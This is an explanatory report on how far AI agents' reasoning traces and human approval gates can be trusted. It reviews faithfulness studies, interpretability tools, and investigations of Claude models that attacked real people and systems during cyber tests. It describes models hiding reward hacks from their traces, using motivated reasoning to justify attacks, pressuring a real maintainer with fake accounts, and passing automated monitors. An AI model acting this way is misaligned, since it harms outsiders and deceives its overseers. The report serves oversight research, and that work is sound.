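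Anthropic used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models that write a long trace before they answer. They asked each model multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to one of the options. They used six kinds of hint.

| Kind of hint | What the model saw |
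|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A |
| Consistency | An earlier reply in which the model appears to have chosen A |
| Visual pattern | Example questions with a mark beside each right answer, and the same mark beside A |
| Metadata | Background data about the question that includes the answer |
| Grader hacking | The code of the program that will mark the answer, which gives it away |
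| Unauthorised information | A message that the model has gained unauthorised access and that the answer is A |

The researchers kept only the pairs in which the model switched to the hinted option when the hint was added. In those cases the hint probably changed the answer, so a faithful trace should mention it. The raw score F is the share of these traces that mention the hint.

Models sometimes switch answers by chance, so the paper adjusts the score:

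F_norm = min(F/α, 1), where α = 1 − q/((n − 2)p)

Here n is the number of options, p is the rate of switching to the hinted option, and q is the rate of switching to any other new option. Suppose a question has four options, p is 30% and q is 6%. The 6% is spread over the two other new options, so chance would send about 3% of answers to the hinted one. That is a tenth of the observed switches to the hinted option, so α is 0.9. Dividing a raw score of 22.5% by 0.9 gives 25%.

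Across all six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. When the hint was the unauthorised information, Claude acknowledged it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Both models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. Claude's score was 44% lower, in relative terms, on a set of graduate-level science questions than on an easier general exam, and R1's was 32% lower. Claude's unfaithful traces were longer on average than its faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

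Training did not solve the problem either. When Anthropic rewarded a model for correct answers, its traces at first mentioned hints more often, but the score levelled off at 28% on the general exam and 20% on the science questions. In another experiment, the hints pointed to wrong answers that earned a reward. The models learned to use these hints in nearly every case, but in five of the six test environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

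Agents that repair production systems read many things that could act as hints, such as old tickets, colleagues' guesses and their own notes on earlier incidents. In Microsoft's worked example, Azure SRE Agent mentioned that a restart had helped in January, but operators can't count on every agent to disclose such hints.

### What an incomplete trace is good for

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that a trace that omits a hint may still contain a great deal of useful information. METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a trace at face value. It treats the trace as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, and asks only whether the scratchpad contains enough for developers to monitor the model in practice.

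On this view, the hints in Anthropic's test were too easy. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, but it needs the scratchpad for a long calculation. METR therefore also tried hints that a model had to work through before it could use them. Models that used these hints nearly always showed the work. METR tentatively concluded that traces might be informative enough for monitoring.

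This suggests that some parts of a repair agent's trace deserve more trust than others. Following a payment failure through several services takes many steps, so most of that work should appear in the text. But the agent needs almost no work to prefer a restart because a note recommends one, so that reason could easily be missing from the trace.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to traces that omit some of the model's reasoning rather than misreport it. The distinction matters less to an engineer if the trace omits the factor that decided the repair.

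Researchers can also find unfaithfulness without planting a hint. They might ask a model whether a memory leak began before a software release and, in a separate conversation, whether the release came before the leak. If the model answers yes to both, with a different argument each time, at least one argument did not produce its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for such contradictions and finds that reasoning models are more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

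Another approach is to alter the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut traces short, reworded them or inserted mistakes. If a model gives the same answer after half of its trace is removed, the answer did not depend on that half. The results vary with the model and the task, so an operator cannot assume that a score from exam questions applies to work on its own servers.

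An operator that stores only the explanation attached to a proposed change, and not the model's thinking, could lose the better evidence of the model's reasons. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines cases in which a model's thinking and its final answer diverge, and *Lie to Me* cites a study suggesting that the thinking may be the more faithful of the two.

METR's argument depends on models needing to write down their reasoning, but newer models need to do this less, so a step that a 2025 model had to write down may leave no text in 2027. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's trace is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The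 UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, similarly warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful techniques for monitoring AI could degrade as the technology develops.

### Examining the activity inside the model

A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works. Researchers who can read them have evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic paper, shows how far this evidence can differ from the model's account. The researchers built a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku from components that respond to recognisable concepts. They traced which components influenced which, then confirmed these influences by suppressing or altering some of the components in the real model.

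One task was to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, about 92. Another worked out only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The sum and the schoolbook method are both correct, so checking the model's explanation would reveal no mistake. The model learned to explain addition from human-written text, but it learned a different way to add during training. Similarly, an agent could give a textbook explanation for a repair that it chose in some other way.

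In another example from the same paper, a user asked the model to check a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by five and rounding down, and mentioned having got 4. The model could not compute the cosine, so it worked backwards from the user's answer and wrote down 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by five. Its written answer looked like an independent check. An engineer who tells an agent "I think it's a memory leak" and asks for a second opinion might get the same kind of check.

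This analysis is slow. The paper reports satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and those prompts were far shorter than an agent's work on an outage. Over the year to December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, moved away from full explanation as its main goal. According to Lindsey, the team now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour in real incidents.

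One of its newer tools translates activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of models for this. The first turns an activation h into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation, ĥ, as close as possible to the original, h. Leaving out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild, so descriptions tend to become more informative. But training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed this with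 other methods.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic uses such tools as the basis of monitors on its working systems but does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Most operators could not use them because they need access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out their models do not provide. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of the tools for some open models, which an operator can run on its own machines.

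### Replaying an attack with different facts

In a replay, researchers rerun a model from some point in the record of a real incident, with some facts changed, to see whether it acts differently. They can do this without access to the model's activations.

AISI used this method on one of its own tests. In July 2026, it asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person with no part in the test,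 into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

In its trace, the model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief was the real reason for the attack. If it was, better information should have stopped the attack.

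Long runs produce more text than a model can handle, so software periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. Another AI system simulated the internet so that the replays could harm nobody. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. In separate copies, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

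When the researchers added about four pieces of evidence of harm, more than half of Mythos 5's answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope. With all 16 pieces added, the model still continued the attack in every replay. An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model went ahead with the attack in three of 25 replays.

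The belief that the maintainer was simulated cannot fully explain the attack, because the model attacked in conditions where it denied that belief when asked. Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between what they did and what they said they believed. The size of the gap depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

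Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 types they judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted target, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must have a dependable solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes the conclusion.

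Every invalid argument supported the view that let the model continue. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite view, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to complete the task influences the conclusion. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments. The researchers say they cannot be confident of the cause because they know too little about how Anthropic trained the model.

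Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the traces from runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A reviewer who searched the other traces for evidence that the model knowingly chose to cause harm would have found none.

To test whether the incident was a one-off, the team built 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. When they held back, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's lack of attempts is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might have attacked if the obstacles had been smaller.

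Opus 5.5's record has its own weakness because newer Anthropic models suspect much more often that their conduct is being tested. The researchers cannot tell whether the models have become better behaved or better at recognising tests. Operators face the same problem when they try out an agent on a test copy of their systems, because an agent that recognises the copy may behave differently in production.

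### How Anthropic inferred its models' motives

In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during cyber exercises built by an outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The models did call the internet a simulation many times in their traces.

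In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then its researchers had studied three of the incidents by reading the traces, asking the models questions at different points in the record, examining activations, and replaying the record with changes.

For Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, the researchers first tested whether the model could recognise the real internet. They showed each tool result from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of the incoming evidence that way. It could read the evidence correctly but did not do so while pursuing the task.

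Questioning the model produced less stable evidence. When copies of Mythos 5 were paused shortly after it committed to the upload, up to 88% of their answers acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero, although the target was just as real. Admissions of harm also rose from 13% to 27% when the model was told that the operators would not read its answer. Similar doubt applies to the PocketOS agent's apology, which was a single answer to one question after the damage.

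The replays gave clearer results, because each compares a model's behaviour under two conditions.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the internet was real | Acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |
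| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target company had existed for years | Engaged the company's system in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Engaged in 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | Never engaged |
| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Never stopped, compared with 5.5% before |
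| Internal research model | Inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real | Always stopped |

With the evidence in the first row, Mythos 5 noted that the target might be real in about 88% of traces, up from about 11% without it. It acted just as often in both cases, so its doubts had little influence on the decision.

Opus 4.7's stated reason is better supported. In its trace, the model acknowledged that the company was real but treated the attack as part of the exercise. Its behavior didn't change when it saw evidence that the company was real, but changed a lot when it saw a sign that access was forbidden, as expected if it was acting on a belief that it had permission. That belief was careless. When the researchers asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

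The research model's results show that written reasoning can affect what a model does. The model stopped in 14% of replays when a neutral sentence was inserted into its reasoning, and in none when the inserted statement said that everything was simulated. But Anthropic also found that the model had read the evidence in a biased way, so a reasoning trace can influence an action and still be an unreliable account of the facts.

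The evidence from activations was weak. Anthropic looked at 234 actions for which Mythos 5's trace explicitly called the environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the text translated from its activations indicated that the environment was real. In 4% of the model's answers to questions, the translation contained phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that such phrases could simply describe the answer, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. It treats these results as suggestive and still gives most weight to traces and answers, which researchers have the most experience interpreting.

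Anthropic's results appear to conflict with AISI's. Anthropic stopped Mythos 5's original plan with a single unambiguous line, while none of the 16 additions in AISI's replays ever stopped the attack. Where the text was added may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the tool result that the model had just received, while AISI put its additions in a long summary.

Another of Anthropic's experiments supports this explanation. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this momentum, meaning that the model is more likely to carry on when more of the recent text is its own activity.

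One limitation of these figures is that a replay started partway through an attack includes the earlier misconduct, which may encourage more. Both teams also used AI models to classify most of the results, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact percentages. Anthropic was investigating its own product, but it has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR access to the records and its staff for an independent review.

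Even with full access, Anthropic found no single root cause for the tendency in its training data, though more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a later test. A forum that asked the company why its model acted as it did would learn which facts and instructions affected the behaviour, but not why training made the model respond to them in this way.

### What operators can establish before a change

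An operator can run hint tests before it gives an agent any authority, using its own tickets and notes as the hints. The result is a rate, such as how often the trace mentions an old note that changed the diagnosis. A low rate would give engineers reason to look for influences missing from the trace, but it would not show whether any particular trace is complete.

If the system can wait, the operator can replay the diagnosis before a particular repair takes place. The agent needs only the stored readings and no power to change anything. An engineer could run it 20 times with the note about January and 20 times without it. If it proposes the restart 19 times with the note and 6 times without, the note accounts for most of the proposals, and the engineer should look for better evidence. Further runs without the reading that supposedly proves the fault would show whether the agent's proposal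 depended on that reading.

A trial of 20 runs detects only large effects. Even if all 20 produce the same proposal, the agent might still choose differently in up to about 14% of runs, at 95% confidence. Twenty runs also cost money and take time, so they suit a planned change or a deletion better than an outage in which users are waiting.

Asking the agent whether its repair could do harm takes much less work than an experiment, and it can reveal a danger the engineer missed. But Mythos 5 said that an attack would harm a real person and then, in replays from the same point, carried it out. A reassuring answer is even less reliable. Operators should therefore not release a change on the basis of the agent's answer, and software outside the model has to enforce any limit. The operator can also repeat the limit immediately before each risky action. Anthropic found the reminder most effective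 at that point, but the model still went ahead in one replay in ten.

A check that reads only the trace has a similar weakness. Anthropic tried automated reviewers that examine transcripts after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. An approval check needs a source other than the trace for facts such as whether a database is in production.

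If a provider monitors a model's activations, the monitors could raise an alarm before an action takes effect. An alarm would be a good reason to hold the change and ask a person. The lack of an alarm would be only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because monitors can miss problems as well as raise false alarms, and the operator usually cannot inspect the monitors.

It is harder to establish why an agent took a past action, and only a full investigation can make much progress. Investigators need the whole transcript, including what the model read and did in the hours before. Even then, replays show what the model tends to do in that situation, which may differ from what it did in the original run. The internal research model appeared to show good judgement when it recognised a real company and stopped its attack, but it stopped in only 5.5% of cases when Anthropic replayed the moment.

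An operator that wants this option has to start storing the necessary records before the change. It also needs the provider to keep the same model version available, because a replay on a newer model would show how a different model behaves.

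## What people do when an agent asks for approval

People who run live systems want to see an agent's reasoning trace, even though it may omit whatever decided the agent's answer. Grafana Labs (2026), which sells monitoring software, surveyed engineers and technology leaders and received 1,363 responses from 76 countries. Among respondents, 95% said it was important for AI tools to explain their reasoning, 77% saw value in AI acting on its own, and 15% did not yet trust it to do so.

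Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) gives the question wording, which makes these figures less striking. The first question was "How important is it to you that AI tools explain their reasoning", with sources, query logic and confidence levels as examples. The 95% includes everyone who answered at least "somewhat important". The question does not mention actions, so the company goes beyond its data when it promotes the video *Why Engineers Don't Trust Autonomous AI* (2026) with the claim that 95% want to see reasoning "before acting". The 77% likewise includes people who found autonomous action only "somewhat valuable", and 49% gave a stronger answer.

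Grafana Labs recruited the survey's respondents online and at industry events, including its own, between October 2025 and January 2026. They may be keener on new tools than most engineers. Grafana Labs is also building AI features, so it benefits from demand for AI. The survey asked what people want, which may differ from what they do when an agent asks for approval.

### How often users say yes

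The best data on how people respond to approval requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until August 2026 asked most users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Users said no much more often when the agent presented a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of those plans.

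Many users skip some or all of the prompts. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let the agent run without prompts in about 20% of sessions. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), experienced users do so in over 40% of sessions, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

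Experienced users therefore seem to replace approval with supervision. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that some of the change may be people adjusting the default settings to their taste. Supervision works well for a long programming task that drifts off course, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was gone within nine seconds.

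### What an approval rate can't show

Reviewers might approve 97% of requests because nearly all of them are good, or because they have stopped reading. The approval rate A depends on three quantities:

A = (1 − h)(1 − f) + h(1 − c)

Here h is the share of requests that are harmful, f is the chance that the reviewer rejects a sound request, and c is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful one. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the reviewer never rejects a sound one. A reviewer who caught every harmful request would approve 99%, and one who approved everything without looking would approve 100%. Claude Code's users reject 3%, which could include all the harmful requests or none. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

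Measuring c requires planting requests known to be harmful and counting how many the reviewer stops. Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with an agent on a coding task. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

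Anthropic published this result to promote its replacement for manual approval, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Engineers might take more care with their own systems, but the decline over a session would be a concern in any job that involves hundreds of prompts.

Reviewers can't reliably judge how often they catch faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the available checks. The programmers found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others.

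People who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or changing production settings, without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not.

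Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings. Approval prompts often lack this detail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. An agent may ask permission to run a script without showing its contents, so even an attentive user cannot judge it.

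### Whether explanations help people say no

Reviewers might catch more mistakes if prompts explained the agent's reasons more clearly. Several early experiments seemed to support this, because people made better decisions when an AI's advice came with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation.

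Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. In the beer and logic tasks, explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

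In a recent trial with a similar result, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

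Participants who received explanations made slightly better decisions overall, because the advice was usually right. But an approval gate exists to stop the rare harmful request, and explanations did not help with that.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, people rejected wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the combined advice. Both assessments came from the same model, and the researchers had selected cars for which it was no more accurate when its assessments agreed, so the agreement gave no reason to trust the advice more. An engineer might be similarly reassured when a second agent endorses a repair, even if both agents run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

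*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources and visible contradictions were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Readers can use sources and contradictions to check an answer, whereas a fluent argument mainly encourages them to agree with it.

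*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, in which people reviewed the work of an agent that does tasks on the web. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

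Anthropic's automated check reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent's explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic also gave it the agent's text and the results of its tool calls, the check performed worse on real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

None of these trials involved changes to production systems. An on-call engineer knows the system and has more at stake than someone pricing a stranger's car, but may also be tired and under pressure to end an outage. Until someone runs a trial with such engineers, operators have little reason to assume that an agent's explanation will help them refuse a bad repair. A safer prompt would first show the stored readings, the dry-run result and the checks the agent omitted, then the agent's argument.

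### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and 1% of them are harmful. If a reviewer sees every request and catches a harmful one with probability c, the number of harmful changes that pass each day is

200 × 0.01 × (1 − c)

At 30 seconds each, the reviews take an hour and 40 minutes. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test, an average of 1.73 of the two harmful requests get through each day.

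More time per request should help. In the table, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each request is assumed to catch 40% of the harmful ones, which is close to the share of hidden faults that programmers fixed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. But five minutes per request adds up to more than 16 hours a day, which is work for at least two people.

The alternative is for software to rank the requests by risk and send only the top 20 to the reviewer, who can then spend five minutes on each without working any longer than before. If r is the share of harmful requests that the ranking puts in the top 20, the number that pass is

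200 × 0.01 × (1 − r × c)

| Requests reviewed | Time for each | Total time per day | Catch rate | Harmful changes that pass per day | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | – | 2.00 | 60 |
| All 200 | 30 seconds | 1 h 40 min | 13.6% | 1.73 | 52 |
| All 200 | 5 minutes | 16 h 40 min | 40% | 1.20 | 36 |
| Riskiest 20, with 80% of the harmful ones | 5 minutes | 1 h 40 min | 40% | 1.36 | 41 |
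| Riskiest 20, with 30% of the harmful ones | 5 minutes | 1 h 40 min | 40% | 1.76 | 53 |

If the risk score ranks requests well, selective review achieves most of the benefit of the long reviews in a tenth of the time. With a poor ranking, it does slightly worse than a quick look at everything. The two methods break even when the top 20 requests contain 34% of the harmful ones. The table counts all harm equally, so selective review prevents more damage than the counts suggest if the ranking is good at finding the most destructive requests.

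Selective review may also keep people more alert, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. With the better ranking, 8% of the requests that reach the reviewer are harmful, compared with 1% when the reviewer sees every request. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an image-labelling study in which individuals missed more than half the targets even when 10% of the images contained one. Combining several people's judgements increased the miss rate, because most of the group tended to make the same mistake. A second reviewer would therefore be more useful with the power to veto a change than with one vote among several.

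Software could also check all 200 requests before any reach a person. Anthropic reports that its automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. At those rates, the check would let through about one harmful change every three days and block slightly less than one sound request a day. Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and they came from Anthropic's own coding work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

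Svoboda's proposal, that people decide in advance what an agent may do, would reduce the number of requests further, but only if people are willing to decide. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had requested. Those asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, yet felt as much in control as the first group. Some of these actions were harmless, such as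 phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so participants may have been glad of them.

An operator can measure its reviewers' catch rate, rather than rely on the assumed one, by planting harmful requests that the gate will never execute. If reviewers stop 20 of 50, their catch rate is probably between 28% and 54%. Telling them about a miss immediately might make them more attentive, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers caught half of the hidden faults that came directly after an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

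### Responsibility without the power to prevent harm

An approval gate that catches few problems still records who approved each change. In the checkout service example, a forum can ask M. Okafor why the restart went ahead, and Okafor, unlike the agent, can lose a job over the answer. Expecting that question may make people more careful about what they delegate. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who accepted less AI autonomy in tasks they were responsible for. A gate also gives someone a chance to refuse. Nobody had that chance in the AWS interruption if Kiro ran its command under the engineer's exemption from the usual second approval.

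The objection is that such a gate puts the blame on a reviewer who lacks the power to prevent harm. If Okafor has 30 seconds for each of 200 requests and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, about 52 harmful changes a month go ahead with Okafor's approval on record. Okafor did not choose the number of requests, the time allowed or the contents of the prompt. Bansal and colleagues raised a similar concern about medicine and other fields that keep a person in the loop for moral or legal reasons. They wrote that if explanations merely make doctors more compliant, the arrangement is "deeply unsatisfactory and ethically fraught". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that the usual display of an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability".

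The objection is right about Okafor but does not show that nobody should answer for the changes. Reviewers can fairly answer for what a careful person would have noticed with the same time and information. If the prompt said that a restart would interrupt purchases in progress and Okafor approved it without reading it, Okafor deserves the blame. Whoever designed the gate should answer for the rest, and in the example that is the head of payment operations. If tests with planted requests had shown that reviewers catch one harmful change in seven and the schedule stayed the same, a forum should question the head first. A legal duty of human oversight, such as the one in the EU AI Act, does not change this unless it also ensures that reviewers have enough time and information.

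To divide the blame this way, a forum needs more detail than a bare approval contains. The record in the example shows that the agent made its proposal at 14:02 and Okafor approved it at 14:06, but not what the prompt displayed or whether Okafor spent those four minutes reading the evidence or dealing with other requests. The gate's software could record all of this without asking Okafor anything.

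## Proposals for audit trails that link actions to responsible people

M. Okafor's approval at 14:06 explains why one restart went ahead, but not why the shop let an AI agent restart its checkout service at all. Somebody made that decision weeks or months earlier and may have recorded it only in an email. A forum that wants to question the head of payment operations needs records of both decisions and some assurance that nobody has edited them since.

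### Approvals and technical events in one log

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose keeping both kinds of decision in one trail. In one of their examples, an invented bank has an AI assistant that answers questions about mortgages. Months after the launch, a customer complains that the assistant recommended an unsuitable product. The bank has to find out which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings it had, and who approved them. In many companies, staff would have to piece this together from configuration files, release logs and email threads.

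The proposed trail is a single chronological log. Emitters, which are small pieces of code attached to engineers' existing tools, add an event whenever somebody trains a model, releases it or changes its settings. People add three other types of event. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control, within a stated time or scope. An attestation is a statement somebody vouches for, such as that the testing was complete. Each of these three entries records the decision's owner, reasons, conditions and supporting documents.

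Shared identifiers connect the technical events to the decisions. An investigator who searches for one deployment of a model finds its settings, changes and approvals in sequence. An organisation can also add its own rules, such as requiring approval before any release.

In the AWS interruption, a risk waiver would have recorded who exempted the engineer from the usual second approval, why, and within what limits.

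The design suits model releases better than an agent's individual actions. Its standard fields identify the model, the dataset and the deployment, but not the system that an agent changed or the command it used. For the checkout restart, the shop would have to record the system and command in a free-form field or define a new event type. The deployment identifier would then link the restart to the approval that put the agent into service, and to the person who gave that approval.

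Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small Python library to show that the parts fit together. One component records training runs and test results, another records requests to a running model, and a command-line tool prompts managers for the details of an approval. They conclude that such a trail is practical and adds little work, but they did not measure the extra work or compare investigators who had the trail with those who did not. They leave it to future research to study how auditors and regulators use such trails.

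### The graph of one change

A chronological log shows that the restart came after the approval, but hundreds of unrelated events may lie between them on a busy day. A provenance graph records the connections directly by linking each step to the data it used and produced.

The usual standard for such graphs is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium. Its nodes are entities (data), activities (processes) and agents, which in PROV can be any person, organisation or program responsible for an activity. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents by adding nodes for the prompt (the text sent to a model), the model and its settings, each call to the model, its response, and each tool use.

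The table shows a graph of this kind for the checkout restart. Each row is an activity, and the links connect one activity's outputs to a later activity's inputs.

| Activity | What it used | What it produced | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Memory alert for copy 2 | A task for the agent | Monitoring system |
| Data retrieval | The task | Stored readings for all three copies | repair-agent-07 |
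| Model call | A prompt with the task and the readings; one version of the model | The diagnosis and the proposed restart | repair-agent-07 |
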